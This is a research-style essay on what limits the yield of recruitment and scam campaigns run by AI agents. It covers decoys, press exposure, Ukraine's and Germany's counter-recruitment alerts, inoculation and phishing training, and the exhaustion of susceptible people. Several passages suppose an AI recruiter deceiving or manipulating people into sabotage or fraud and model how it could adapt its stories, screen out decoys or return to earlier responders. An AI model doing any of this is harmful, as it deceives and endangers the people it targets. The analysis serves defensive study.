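In the simulations, the scammer lost 5 points for every turn spent on a decoy, gained 100 when a real victim paid, and lost 20 for abandoning a conversation. Its average profit became negative once decoys made up between 55% and 60% of its targets. The researchers fitted two of the costs to data from a real decoy system but assumed most of the other values, so they warn against treating the threshold as a forecast.

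Reaching that share may take fewer decoys than it seems, because the model starts after the first contact, and decoys can answer every message while most people ignore strangers. In the invented campaign, 40,000 out of a million people reply, so about 49,000 decoys that always replied would make up 55% of the conversations.

The scammer defends itself by screening its targets and dropping anyone who seems fake. As the share of decoys rose from 5% to 80%, the share of conversations it abandoned went from under 1% to 77.6%. A recruiter that screens this way could also drop some real people who sound like decoys. In the simulations this loss was small until decoys were very common, and about half of the real victims paid for most decoy shares tested.

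The effect on yield depends on whether defenders add decoys as campaigns grow. If decoys always make up 30% of the people who reply, they waste the same share of conversations at every size. If their number stays fixed, their share shrinks as the campaign reaches more people. When Satyam and colleagues simulated spreading the same decoys over eight times as many people, the scammer's total earnings rose about sevenfold, nearly in proportion to the number of people.

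Exposing the scammer's bank accounts changes the shape of the curve much more. Each simulated campaign had 50 mule accounts, lost one whenever a decoy obtained its details, and ended when none were left. Contacting people eight times as fast ended the campaign sooner but barely changed the number of conversations (672 compared with 681). A real operation could recruit more mules, in which case decoys would raise its costs rather than limit its size.

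Wasted time would matter little to an AI recruiter whose conversations cost almost nothing. When Satyam and colleagues cut the scammer's cost per turn to an eighth, the scammer stopped abandoning conversations and earned more from each, but decoys obtained account details in 32% of their conversations, up from 22%. Decoys would therefore threaten a cheap AI campaign mainly by finding things that are expensive to replace. A campaign that pays couriers could lose bank accounts and delivery addresses, whereas one that asks people to turn up at a park has little for decoys to find because it has already told everyone where to go.

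## Press exposure and official alerts

Exposure means a public report that links many separate contacts to one campaign. Someone who turns down an odd job offer doesn't know that ten thousand other people received it too, but a newspaper, police force or AI company may be able to connect the offers. The report can reach a whole country in a day, including people the campaign has not yet contacted, and it gives platforms, police and lawmakers a reason to act.

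Exposure also reaches people who already work for the campaign. The Latin American researchers at the Social Research Center could learn from OpenAI's report who really employed them, which their friends and families probably had no way of finding out.

### How exposure could bend the curve

A larger campaign leaves more witnesses, so it is more likely to make the news, and people who have seen the news should be harder to recruit. If all of that holds, the number of recruits grows more slowly than the campaign does.

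Suppose each contact has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a news story about the campaign, and the story permanently cuts the recruitment rate from one recruit per 1,000 contacts to one per 2,000.

| Contacts | Chance of a story | Expected recruits | Recruits without exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 9.8 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 82 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | Nearly 100% | 550 | 1,000 |

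The curve is most sublinear at around 250,000 contacts, where 10% more contacts bring about 8% more recruits. Beyond that it straightens, because the damage is already done. Ten million contacts would bring about 5,050 recruits, just over nine times as many as a million. A shutdown puts a ceiling on recruitment, but a story that merely makes people warier does not. (The story could of course cause a shutdown.)

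People also forget news stories. If each story halved recruitment for only a month, the loss would depend on how many contacts the campaign makes each month rather than how many it makes in total. A campaign making 10,000 contacts a month would lose about 5% of its recruits over the long run, and one making 100,000 a month would lose about 32%.

A news story might even help the recruiter by making people aware that they could earn money. RentAHuman, the marketplace where AI agents hire people, grew amid press coverage. If the story in the example raised the recruitment rate by a fifth instead of halving it, a million contacts would bring 1,180 recruits, and the number of recruits would grow faster than the number of contacts.

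### Ukraine's campaign against Russian recruiters

Since 2024, Russian intelligence services have recruited Ukrainians online to burn soldiers' cars, damage railways and carry bombs. Perepechko (2025), in *Since spring 2024, over 700 people recruited by the Russian Federation*, reports that handlers promise between $100 and $1,000. Published accounts describe human handlers, but an AI agent could also message strangers, ask them to do a simple errand and promise to pay.

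In December 2024 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) launched a Telegram chatbot called "Burn the FSB-man", named after Russia's Federal Security Service. According to the SBU's *SSU calls on Ukrainians to report attempts of recruitment*, people can use it to report a recruiter's phone number or nickname, the app they used and the target they proposed. These details can show that the same recruiter approached different people. The agency also puts up outdoor advertisements, makes videos, works with influencers and sends officers into schools.

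The chatbot received 50 reports in its first few days (dev.ua, *Fifty appeals were received by the SBU in a few days*). The total had passed 5,000 by April 2025 (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts*, 2025) and 18,000 by February 2026 (LB.ua, *The SBU chat-bot on recruitment attempts has already received over 18,000 reports*, 2026). Both periods averaged somewhat more than 1,000 reports a month, which means that public interest did not fade after the launch, but also that recruiters were still contacting many people.

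Nobody has published the number of recruitment attempts, so we can't calculate what share of people report them. Among children, the share is probably small. By July 2025, almost 70 minors had told the police about an attempt to recruit them, while 62 had taken part in sabotage since the start of that year (Pavliuk, 2025, *Ukraine police report 70 minors targeted for recruitment by Russian secret services*). If most children who receive an offer refuse it, most of those who refuse must be keeping quiet or reporting it to someone other than the police. By late November 2026, 285 had gone to the police, according to Ukraine's deputy police chief, Нєбитов (*Географія ворожого вербування*).

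### Did recruitment fall?

The obvious test is to compare the periods before and after the campaign. Ukrainian officials have published several counts that allow this comparison, but the results conflict.

The SBU's annual report, *Звіт про діяльність СБУ 2025* (2026), records 870 acts of sabotage and terrorism in 2025, almost a third more than in 2024. Кравченко's *Понад 30 терактів і 11 отруєнь військових від початку року* (2026) gives the police's separate count of terrorist acts. RegioNews' *Автівки військових* (2025) reports police figures for arson attacks on soldiers' vehicles.

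| What officials counted | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and terrorism (SBU) | About 660 | 870 | Over 300 in about eight months |
| Terrorist acts organised through recruits (police) | 9 | 61 | 31 so far |
| Arson attacks on soldiers' vehicles (police) | 352 | 78 in the first three months | |

The 78 arson attacks in early 2025 were 11% fewer than in an average three-month period of 2024. A successful alert would produce a fall like this, but the trend may have started earlier. UNN's *Recruitment of teenagers by russians* reports that, according to the head of Ukraine's juvenile police, the recruitment of children peaked in spring 2024, more than six months before the chatbot existed. Recruiters were also moving from arson to explosives, which would reduce the number of burned cars even if just as many people agreed to take part.

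The monthly rate for 2026 is little more than half that of 2025, but the 2026 figure may leave out unsolved cases. SBU's *The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor* (2026) says that the authorities solved 249 of the cases and prevented 84, which add up to the full total of 333. If unsolved cases are missing, the comparison with the 870 for 2025 is invalid. The police count of terrorist acts shows a much smaller fall, if any.

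Officials disagree about teenagers too. The juvenile police chief said in the same statement that fewer children were becoming involved and more were reporting approaches, which he credited to the authorities' work. But LB.ua's *Я знав що це допомога росіянам. Шкодую. Це дурість* (2026) reports that, according to the SBU, the number of recruited teenagers rose over the year to September 2026. Any earlier improvement may not have lasted, or the two agencies may be counting different things.

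Incident counts are also a poor measure of recruitment. An SBU officer told LB.ua that Russian handlers now divide a bombing among several Ukrainians who don't know one another. One buys a phone, another buys wires, a third assembles the device and a fourth plants it. All four count as recruits, since each carries out a task for the campaign, but together they produce one incident. Recruitment could therefore rise while the number of attacks falls. Splitting up the work also leaves each witness with less to report.

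A before-and-after comparison can't show how many attacks there would have been without the alerts, because Russia may have tried harder in 2025. The school visits allow a better test. The authorities selected certain schools in each region, so recruitment at those schools could be compared with recruitment at similar schools that officers didn't visit. This would remove the effect of changes in Russia's efforts. SBU adviser Olena Semykina offers a single case as evidence, from Ternopil Region. A few days after a talk, a student told a police officer that someone had tried to recruit her, and her report helped prevent a crime and identify the handler.

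Evidence from fraud has a similar gap, because the scam survey by DeLiema and colleagues didn't measure losses before and after a news story or an official alert.

### Recruits who already know

People who see an official alert may already know what it warns about. In March 2026 a 17-year-old whom LB.ua calls Danylo helped a friend burn a camouflage-painted car in Kyiv. He knew that the order came from Russia, that the car belonged to a soldier, and that the handler might cheat them, but he wanted a new phone. The handler had promised $1,500 but paid $500, complaining that the car didn't run, and Danylo got 2,000 hryvnias (less than $50) of it. The SBU arrested Danylo and his friend four days later.

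Danylo may be fairly typical. According to Perepechko, an SBU spokesman said that most of the people detained had acted knowingly. Revealing who is behind the offers will do little to stop people who act knowingly. A warning about strangers would not have helped Danylo either, because the offer reached him through his friend.

He told LB.ua that he never expected to be caught. Handlers often assure teenagers that they are too young to be punished, although criminal responsibility for some serious offences starts at 14 in Ukraine, as Fakty ICTV's *Поджоги, взрывчатка и диверсии* (2026) explains. Alerts can correct that belief and warn that handlers sometimes blow up their own recruits. In Ivano-Frankivsk in March 2025, handlers remotely detonated a bomb that two teenagers were carrying, killing one and badly injuring the other.

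Official figures might not frighten a teenager who looked them up. Fakty ICTV reports that Russia recruited 365 Ukrainian minors between 2024 and 2026, about 26% of all recruits. Prosecutors had brought cases against 45 minors since the full-scale invasion began in 2022, and courts had convicted 23 of them. The agencies may define recruitment differently, but a reader could easily conclude from these figures that most recruits escape punishment.

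Many of the likeliest recruits never see the alert, even when the story reaches most of a country's adults. Semykina says that simply informing children doesn't work, and that it is an illusion to think they watch the national television news or read news sites. This is why officers started visiting schools and handing out personal phone numbers.

### Recruiters change their story

In 2024 and early 2025, recruiters usually offered easy money. By June 2025, the SBU was warning that Russian agents had begun to pose as Ukrainian officials. The SBU officer who spoke to LB.ua describes a shift from luring people with money to pressuring them. For example, a person is paid to move a bag, then gets a call saying that the bag contained weapons and that only another errand will keep them out of prison. SBU's *SSU warns* (2026) reports that impersonation of Ukrainian officials increased further in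 2026.

The new approach also let recruiters target older people. In 2025 they began phoning people in their seventies and claiming to be from the SBU. Semykina says that people who lived under the Soviet Union tend to trust such callers completely. One retired soldier could not believe, even after his arrest, that he hadn't been working for his own country. An alert about Russian agents may even help this deception by making a request to catch one sound more plausible.

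The timing fits the idea that publicity made the old offer less effective, but there are other possible explanations. Russia wanted more bombings and killings, which people may refuse to carry out for money whatever they have read. The impersonation script was also already in use. Кравченко reports that, before using it for recruitment, fraudulent call centres in occupied territory used it to extract money, with 449 such frauds under investigation.

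Ukraine has changed its alerts in response. The 2026 advertisements warn that the FSB "will become anyone" to turn a person into a traitor, and show recruiters posing as employers, volunteers, police officers and romantic partners. They advise people to watch for requests to deliver an unknown parcel, photograph a building or buy certain materials, whoever is asking.

Changing the story still makes more work for the recruiter, since a threatening phone call and a forged summons take more effort than a post offering $500. If publicity forced this change, it increased the work per recruit even if it didn't reduce the number of recruits. This would burden an AI campaign much less, because it could write and test new stories with little effort.

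### Germany's warning about disposable agents

Germany launched its own campaign, "Kein Wegwerf-Agent werden!" ("Don't become a disposable agent!"), in September 2025. In *BKA und Nachrichtendienste warnen vor Anwerbeversuchen für Spionage und Sabotage* (BKA, BND, BfV and BAMAD, 2025), the federal criminal police and the three federal intelligence services describe how suspected Russian services recruit people over social media for arson, property damage, drone flights and photography, sometimes for very little pay. Many of these recruits don't know who has hired them, so naming the employer would tell them something important, which it would not have done for Danylo.

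In May 2026 members of parliament asked the government how well the campaign was working. The government replied in *Einsatz und Gefährdungslage durch sogenannte Wegwerfagenten (Low Level Agenten)* (Bundesregierung, 2026) that the campaign had drawn public attention and thereby achieved its goal. Attention was only one of the goals, since the press release had also set out to stop people from accepting offers and get them to report recruiters. The government kept the number of known approaches secret. It also gave no number of investigations, because federal prosecutors don't record whether a suspect is a disposable agent and would have to search an enormous number of files by hand.

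The government reported an increase in tips about Russian espionage and sabotage. More tips could mean that the public had become more alert, that Russia was recruiting more people, or both.

In April 2026, Germany also raised the maximum penalty for working as an agent of a foreign intelligence service from five years in prison to ten, and removed the option of a fine in ordinary cases. The government attributes the change to the growing threat from espionage, which suggests that exposure of a large recruitment effort can lead to new laws. But the longer sentence applies equally to recruits of small and large campaigns, so if it deters anyone, it causes a fixed loss once the law is in force. The government expects foreign services to keep using such recruits for the long term because they are cheap and pose little risk to the people who hire them.

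### Secret AI accounts on Reddit

Over about four months ending in early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used undisclosed AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The researchers told the forum's moderators only afterwards, and the moderators informed users in April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

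The accounts tried to change people's minds and didn't ask anyone to carry out a task, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about recruitment. It shows that AI accounts can operate for months on a forum of argumentative people before the public hears about them. Because the posting had already stopped, nobody can compare how persuasive the accounts were before and after exposure. The consequences also depended on the operators having names, employers and reputations. A university could hardly have continued after such a scandal, but an anonymous criminal group might just open new accounts.

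### One campaign or the whole method

Some alerts identify a particular campaign, while others describe a way of recruiting that many campaigns share. Publishing a recruiter's phone number hinders only the recruiter who uses it, but a public warning that a stranger who pays for photographs of a railway may be a foreign agent hinders every recruiter who makes that offer, including those who have just started.

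Press coverage can affect the yield of a single campaign differently from the combined yield of many. Suppose coverage of earlier campaigns has made the public permanently half as likely to accept a certain kind of offer. A new campaign would then get 5 recruits from 10,000 contacts and 500 from a million. Its yield grows linearly with contacts because the acceptance rate had already fallen before it began. The combined yield of all the campaigns is still sublinear, because their contacts produced the coverage that made later campaigns less successful.

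The Ukrainian figures don't separate these effects, because the chatbot, which collects details of individual recruiters, and the advertisements, which warn about the method, started within the same few months. The figures also cover an effort with many handlers, which could continue after some of them were exposed. A report that identified an AI campaign run from a single system would harm it more, while a warning about unknown parcels would harm it about as much as it would any other campaign.

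## Inoculation and learned distrust

Inoculation warns people, as an alert does, but also gives them practice in resisting persuasion. The psychologist William McGuire developed the theory in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines. If people meet a weak version of an argument and see someone refute it, they should be better able to resist the full-strength version later. Saleh, Roozenbeek and colleagues explain in *Active inoculation boosts attitudinal resistance against extremist persuasion techniques* (2021) that McGuire originally wanted to protect people from "brainwashing".

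An inoculation has two parts. First, a forewarning tells people that someone may try to manipulate them, which should motivate them to defend themselves. Then a weakened example of manipulation, with an explanation of what is wrong with it, prepares them to refute real attempts.

People can also become harder to recruit without any training. Someone who has turned down one recruiter may find it easier to turn down the next, and someone who gets scam texts every day may stop answering strangers altogether. These changes affect the yield curve differently from training because refusals and unwanted messages accumulate as a campaign grows, while school lessons take place regardless of its size.

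Suppose training reaches 30% of the people a campaign might contact and halves their chance of agreeing. The campaign then loses 15% of its recruits, whatever its size, unless the authorities train more people in response to its growth.

### What training achieves in experiments

Researchers usually express the effect of training as *d*, the difference between the average scores of trained and untrained people divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Saleh and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 41 inoculation experiments with an average *d* of 0.43. At that size, the average trained person does better than about two thirds of untrained people.

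In most recent experiments, people learn to recognise manipulation techniques, which helps them with arguments they have never seen. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made 90-second videos about five techniques, including scapegoating and false dichotomies. In the first five studies, Americans watched one of these videos or an unrelated one, then rated ten invented social media posts. The videos improved recognition, with effect sizes between 0.28 and 0.68. The effect on what people said they would share was much smaller, between 0.10 and 0.22, and wasn't statistically significant in two of the five studies.

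The researchers also ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, YouTube showed some of them a headline and asked which technique it used. Across 22,632 answers, viewers recognised the technique about 5% more often than a control group. This was slightly below the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance was worthwhile. But each view cost only about five cents, so a government could show such a video to a million people for roughly $50,000.

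Saleh and colleagues tested a game, *Radicalise*, that trains people to resist recruitment. The player recruits for the Anti-Ice Freedom Front, an absurd group that wants to blow up the polar ice caps. The player finds a vulnerable person, gains their trust, isolates them from friends and family, and pressures them to commit a crime. An AI recruiter with plenty of time for conversation could follow the same steps.

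In the experiment, 291 people in Britain played either *Radicalise* or Tetris for about 15 minutes, then rated how manipulative a recruiter's invented WhatsApp messages were on a seven-point scale. The *Radicalise* players gave an average rating of 6.22 and the Tetris players 5.64 (*d* = 0.71). In *Inoculating Against Extremist Persuasion Techniques*, Saleh, van der Linden and colleagues report that the game also helped 191 people in post-conflict regions of Iraq spot manipulative messages. But the researchers who ran the British trial say they can't be sure that better ratings mean more resistance to real extremists.

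Braddock (2019), in *Vaccinating Against Hate*, came a little closer to recruitment by measuring whether people intended to support an extremist group. He gave 357 people in the United States an inoculation message or a control message before they read left-wing or right-wing propaganda. Inoculated people felt more reactance, the urge to push back against pressure, and found the extremist group less credible. Both reactions were associated with a weaker intention to support it. Intending to support a group is still far from acting for it, and an experiment with a few hundred ordinary people is unlikely to include many who would act.

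Fraud training has produced larger effects, though again on hypothetical choices. *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021) surveyed about 2,000 American adults. Some watched a three-minute video about fraudsters' techniques, some read the same information and some got nothing. All of them then rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they would be to invest in several offers.

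| Group | Fraudulent offers | Legitimate offer |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.41 | 5.14 |
| Text | 3.03 | 4.51 |
| Video | 3.21 | 4.80 |

Training also made people warier of the legitimate offer, but much less so. It therefore mostly taught them to tell good offers from bad ones.

However, the training worked better for people with more financial knowledge and higher cognitive ability. Among people with less of both, those who had received only the text thought six months later that the fraudulent investments were less likely to lose money than their untrained counterparts did. If the people most likely to be recruited also learn least from training, average results overstate how many recruits it prevents.

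### How quickly training wears off

In Burke and colleagues' study, participants who got no reminder after the training were no better at spotting fraud six months later than people who had never been trained. Those who got a reminder at three months still did better than untrained people at six months.

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) measured the decline in more detail, in five experiments with 11,759 participants. The table gives *d* for three kinds of training. The experiments used different tests, so the rows show how the effect of each kind faded, not which kind worked best.

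| Training | At once | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about climate misinformation | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game about misinformation techniques | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The evidence on videos is mixed, because Maertens and colleagues also describe video effects that lost significance within two weeks. Boosters worked best when they repeated the content of the lesson. A booster that only reminded people of the threat didn't make them more motivated to resist, and how much people remembered best predicted how long the training's effects lasted. McGuire's theory treats the feeling of threat as essential, and that feeling may still matter for getting people to pay attention initially. But a government that wants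 lasting protection would do better to repeat the lesson than to remind people of the threat.

The scam a warning covers also affects how long the warning works. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* describes an experiment in which volunteers phoned 895 people whom the US Postal Inspection Service had identified as fraud victims. Some heard about the scam that the researchers planned to imitate, some heard about a different scam, and the rest answered questions about television. Two or four weeks later, the researchers tried the imitation scam on them. Both warnings helped, and the one about the imitated scam led to more outright refusals, but it seemed to lose its effect over time, unlike the warning about a different scam.

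Because protection fades, a campaign of any size will meet more resistance if it starts the week after a school visit than if it starts six months later.

### Phishing training and the gap between quizzes and behaviour

The best evidence on how trained people behave comes from simulated phishing. In the study by Ho and colleagues, a hospital system randomly divided its employees into five groups and sent them all a fake phishing email each month. Employees in four of the groups saw a training page if they clicked the link, while those in the fifth saw only an error message.

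Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. After adjusting for differences between the emails, the researchers estimate that training made a person about 9.5% less likely to click. The same reduction in recruitment would leave a campaign with about 905 recruits instead of 1,000. The employees' compulsory annual security course had even less effect. People who had just taken it clicked about as often as people who had taken it a year before.

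In another workplace experiment, *Phishing in Organizations* found that this kind of training could make employees more likely to fall for phishing. A smaller follow-up by the same research group, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small improvement, but according to Ho and colleagues, emails that merely warned of consequences for failing future tests worked just as well. This suggests that the reminder helped employees, rather than the content of the training.

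Training does much better in the laboratory partly because hospital employees hardly looked at theirs. More than half of the training sessions at the hospital lasted ten seconds or less, and employees completed only 24% of them. Volunteers in one laboratory study spent 15 minutes on their training. Hospital employees who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later than those who started one and gave up. This may be because more careful employees were more likely to finish, although finishing a non-interactive lesson brought no such benefit.

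A quiz also prompts people to look for manipulation, which a recruiter will not do. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested people in a social media feed and found that psychological inoculation had limited effectiveness against misinformation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 7,286 participants in which training helped people identify emotional manipulation but didn't help them tell true from false unless they also got a reminder to think about accuracy.

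Training can still change behaviour in an artificial setting. For *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) showed 2,430 people in Britain real misinformation on a simulated social network. Inoculated people engaged with it less, and inoculation worked better than labelling posts as false. But the hospital employees were busy working when the emails arrived, and most of a recruiter's targets would be too.

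Training may also make people overconfident. Roozenbeek and colleagues' videos and the *Radicalise* game increased people's confidence in their judgements, and *Content, Nudges and Incentives* identifies overconfidence as a possible side effect of phishing training. Someone who feels sure they can spot a recruiter may be more willing to chat with a friendly stranger.

Even perfect recognition would do little to stop recruits like Danylo, the teenager in Kyiv, who already know whom they are working for.

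### Warnings about AI persuasion

Nearly all of this research used posts, emails or advertisements. *AI Watchdog* points out that inoculation may not carry over to conversations, where a manipulative remark can appear among helpful ones and the person has to respond in real time.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, September 2026) gives some reason for optimism. In its two studies, 3,208 Americans talked to an AI that was trying to change their political opinions. Some first read a short warning that someone can prompt a language model to persuade or manipulate, and that the model may present information selectively. One study used GPT-4.1 and the topic of housing, and the other used Grok 4.5 and a topic drawn at random from a list of 15.

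Without a warning, people's opinions moved an average of 8.4 points toward the AI's side on a 100-point scale. The warning cut this change by about 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Some participants also learned which side the AI would argue for, but this didn't protect them significantly better. The warnings didn't significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI overall. The paper has not yet gone through peer review.

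This is a large effect for a few sentences of text, but people read the warning just before the conversation, so its effect had no time to fade. They also knew they were talking to an AI. Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act, as the petition experiments showed. A warning about one-sided information might help against political argument but do little against an offer of $50 to collect a parcel.

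Such a warning would cause a fixed loss if an app displayed it before every conversation. But a recruiter on WhatsApp can use any model, and the target never sees the AI provider's website or its warnings. The messaging platform would have to detect the AI and display the warning itself.

It is also unclear whether people become less willing to cooperate when they learn that a recruiter is an AI. In an experiment with 5,198 participants, Chen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue for immigration, sometimes claiming to be human and sometimes identifying itself as an AI. The combined results for the two versions were about as persuasive as humans, both immediately and five weeks later, but they can't isolate the effect of disclosure. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study titled *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, but a label on a message may matter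 less than finding out that a friend of several weeks is a machine.

Nobody seems to have tested how people respond to a request for real help when they are told it comes from an AI. In Gressel and colleagues' trial, participants thought both of their partners were human. Some people might be unwilling to run an errand for a machine, while others might not mind if they were paid. On a marketplace like RentAHuman, workers already expect their employer to be an AI.

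### Does a failed approach protect its target?

A clumsy recruitment attempt might inoculate its target against a better one, but only if the target notices it, thinks about it and sees through it. In the invented campaign that contacts a million people, 760,000 get the message and never reply. Many of them will have deleted it without reading it, which gives them little practice in refuting such messages.

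If refusing does build resistance, it reduces recruitment only when a campaign returns to people it has already approached. Suppose each refusal halves a person's chance of agreeing next time, and a campaign recruits 1,000 people by contacting each of the million people within reach once. Approaching everyone again would bring in about 500 more, and a third round about 250. The total would never exceed about 2,000, however many rounds followed. If each refusal reduced the chance by only 20%, the limit would be about 5,000.

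The hospital study gives a rough idea of how much resistance to expect. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked on a fake link, and after eight months 56% had clicked on at least one. Among those who had not yet clicked, an average of about 10% did so in each later month. Hundreds of people clicked on the eighth email after avoiding the first seven.

Resisting an email therefore gave people little protection, if any. The later emails were more tempting on average, though, so people who had held out were doing somewhat better than their colleagues. They may have learned something, or they may have been more cautious to begin with. Separating these explanations would require a group of employees who received none of these emails in the early months, but everyone in this study received one.

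A recruiter can even learn from a failed approach whom to approach again. In the invented campaign, 40,000 people reply and 1,000 of them act, so someone who replies has a 2.5% chance of becoming a recruit, compared with 0.1% for a stranger. If people who replied but backed out are only a tenth as likely to agree the second time, their chance is 0.25%, still 2.5 times a stranger's. A campaign that kept records could therefore do better by returning to these people than by writing to new ones, at least until they tired of being contacted.

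People who have fallen for one approach are more likely than others to fall for another. At the hospital, nearly half of the employees who clicked once clicked again, and 3.5% of all employees clicked at least four times, compared with the about 1% expected if all employees had been equally likely to click on each email. Ho and colleagues also describe a study in which employees who had failed at least five phishing tests in two years took an intensive course but still failed later tests more often than their coworkers.

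How people respond to links at work is weak evidence of how repeat fraud victims would behave, since those victims may have lost their savings and become more wary as a result. The phone experiment with 895 fraud victims shows that warnings can help them, but it had no comparison group of people who had never been defrauded, so it can't show whether victims are easier to deceive than other people.

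Repeat victims let a single campaign get more work done but don't increase its yield. They matter more to another campaign that obtains a list of their names, because it can start with people who have already said yes to someone.

### Distrust of a whole channel

People who get too many unwanted approaches may stop responding to a channel altogether, whoever is contacting them. Response rates to American telephone surveys, for example, have fallen over several decades, and honest pollsters now struggle to reach people who assume that an unknown number means a salesman or a scam. The analogy is imperfect because caller ID and mobile phones also made calls easier to ignore, but it suggests that a channel can lose much of its usefulness without any one caller being responsible.

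An AI recruiter faces the same problem if it relies on people answering strangers. Suppose people become 10% less likely to accept an offer for every 100 million unwanted messages sent through a channel, and 100 campaigns each send a million messages at the same time. Each campaign would get about 949 recruits instead of 1,000. Its own messages would account for only about half a recruit of that loss, and the other campaigns' messages would account for the rest.

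As with press coverage of a whole method, the combined yield of all campaigns grows more slowly than their combined size, but any one campaign could double in size and hardly be affected by the distrust it added. No campaign therefore has much reason to hold back. In a small channel, more of the harm a campaign does falls on the campaign itself. If it posted half of all the jobs on a small freelance site and cheated the workers, it would cause much of the distrust that later made its own offers fail.

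The loss also falls on people with honest reasons to contact strangers, such as employers, charities and banks. They have an incentive to restore trust, and education may help. Byrne, Putman and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud*, ran a laboratory experiment with very small businesses in Nigeria, where fraudsters impersonate providers of digital financial services. Lessons about fraud increased the owners' trust in these services and how likely they were to use them in future, presumably because the owners felt better able to tell real messages from fake ones.

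*AI Watchdog* cites a meta-analysis of 33 inoculation experiments, with 37,075 participants, that likewise found that inoculation improved people's judgement without making them generally distrustful. People who can tell good offers from bad ones will keep answering strangers, including AI recruiters. Deceptive offers should fail more often, but people might be more willing to listen to an AI that makes an honest offer of paid work.

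## Running out of susceptible people

A campaign can run out of people to recruit even if no platform bans it, no one warns people about it and people don't learn to distrust strangers. If only 1,000 people within reach would ever agree to take part, it can recruit at most 1,000. Its recruits per contact may start to fall long before it reaches that limit, because more and more of the people who would agree have already been recruited.

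### The curve for a fixed pool

Suppose a campaign can reach *N* people. Of these, *S* are susceptible and say yes the first time they hear from it, while the rest always say no. The campaign picks someone at random for each contact and keeps no records, so it sometimes contacts the same person twice.

Take one susceptible person. Each contact has a 1 − 1/*N* chance of going to somebody else, so all *n* contacts miss her with probability (1 − 1/*N*)^*n*. When *N* is large, this is almost exactly e^(−*n*/*N*). The campaign therefore reaches her with probability 1 − e^(−*n*/*N*), and adding up the chances for all the susceptible people gives the yield:

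Y(*n*) = *S*(1 − e^(−*n*/*N*))

If 1,000 people out of a million are susceptible, the campaign gets 95 recruits from 100,000 contacts, 632 from a million and 950 from three million. The last two million contacts produce about half as many recruits as the first million. If recruits brought in friends, the campaign would run out of susceptible people sooner.

The elasticity is *x*/(e^*x* − 1), where *x* = *n*/*N*. It falls from 0.95 at 100,000 contacts to 0.58 at a million and 0.16 at three million. Warnings change the curve in the same way, and the two curves are identical if each contact leads to one effective warning.

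The size of the susceptible pool doesn't affect the elasticity. In a population of a million, a million random contacts reach 63% of susceptible people on average, whether there are 10 of them or 100,000. A smaller pool means fewer recruits from a campaign of any size, but returns diminish noticeably only once the campaign has contacted a sizeable share of everyone it can reach. A campaign that contacts 10,000 random adults in a country of 50 million can expect to reach only a tiny share of the susceptible people, whether one person in ten is susceptible or one in a million.

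### Who hears from the campaign first

A campaign that keeps a list of the people it has tried can avoid contacting anyone twice. It then gains one recruit per thousand contacts until it has contacted everybody, and stops at 1,000 recruits. Because the rate stays constant until then, the campaign could not tell from its results that it was about to run out of people.

When a campaign contacts the best prospects first, like the sorted campaign described earlier, the number of recruits per contact falls from the start. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) models an attacker who scores each potential target. In one of its examples, a random susceptible person scores higher than a random person who isn't susceptible 90% of the time. The last column of the table applies that example to the population of a million.

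| Contacts | Random, with repeats | Random, no repeats | Best prospects first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 95 | 100 | 700 |
| 1,000,000 | 632 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 950 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A hundred times as many contacts, from 10,000 to a million, bring the sorted campaign only about three times as many recruits.

A new campaign may not be able to sort people this well. Herley points out that an attacker needs a good scoring system to find rare victims, but might need hundreds of known victims to build one. At one recruit per thousand random contacts, finding 200 recruits to learn from would take about 200,000 contacts. Recruitment would speed up as the campaign learned whom to approach, so the number of recruits could grow faster than the number of contacts for a while before levelling off.

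### Why scammers screen people out

Herley's title refers to a puzzle about scam emails that promise a share of a fortune. On a website that catalogues them, 51% gave Nigeria as the source of the money and 34% named another West African country. Many people associate Nigeria with scams, so mentioning it would seem to alert recipients to the fraud.

Herley's explanation is that sending the email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence, and most people who might reply would back out before paying. An absurd story puts most of them off at the start. A more believable email would probably find more victims, but the scammer would waste so much time on everyone else that profits would fall.

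Screening therefore saves effort without making anyone more susceptible, and it loses some people who would have paid. Whether to screen depends on the cost of a failed conversation. In Herley's model, talking to everyone is profitable if the share who would pay is greater than *C*/(*G* + *C*), where *C* is the cost of a failed attempt and *G* is the net gain from a successful one.

In the invented campaign, 2.5% of the people who reply go on to act, which means 39 failed conversations for every recruit. Talking to everyone who replies is profitable if a recruit is worth more than those 39 conversations cost. That threshold is $780 if each failed conversation takes $20 of a human operator's time, but only $1.95 if an AI can hold it for five cents. An AI campaign would have much less reason to screen people than the romance-baiting teams do, but it would still run out of susceptible people.

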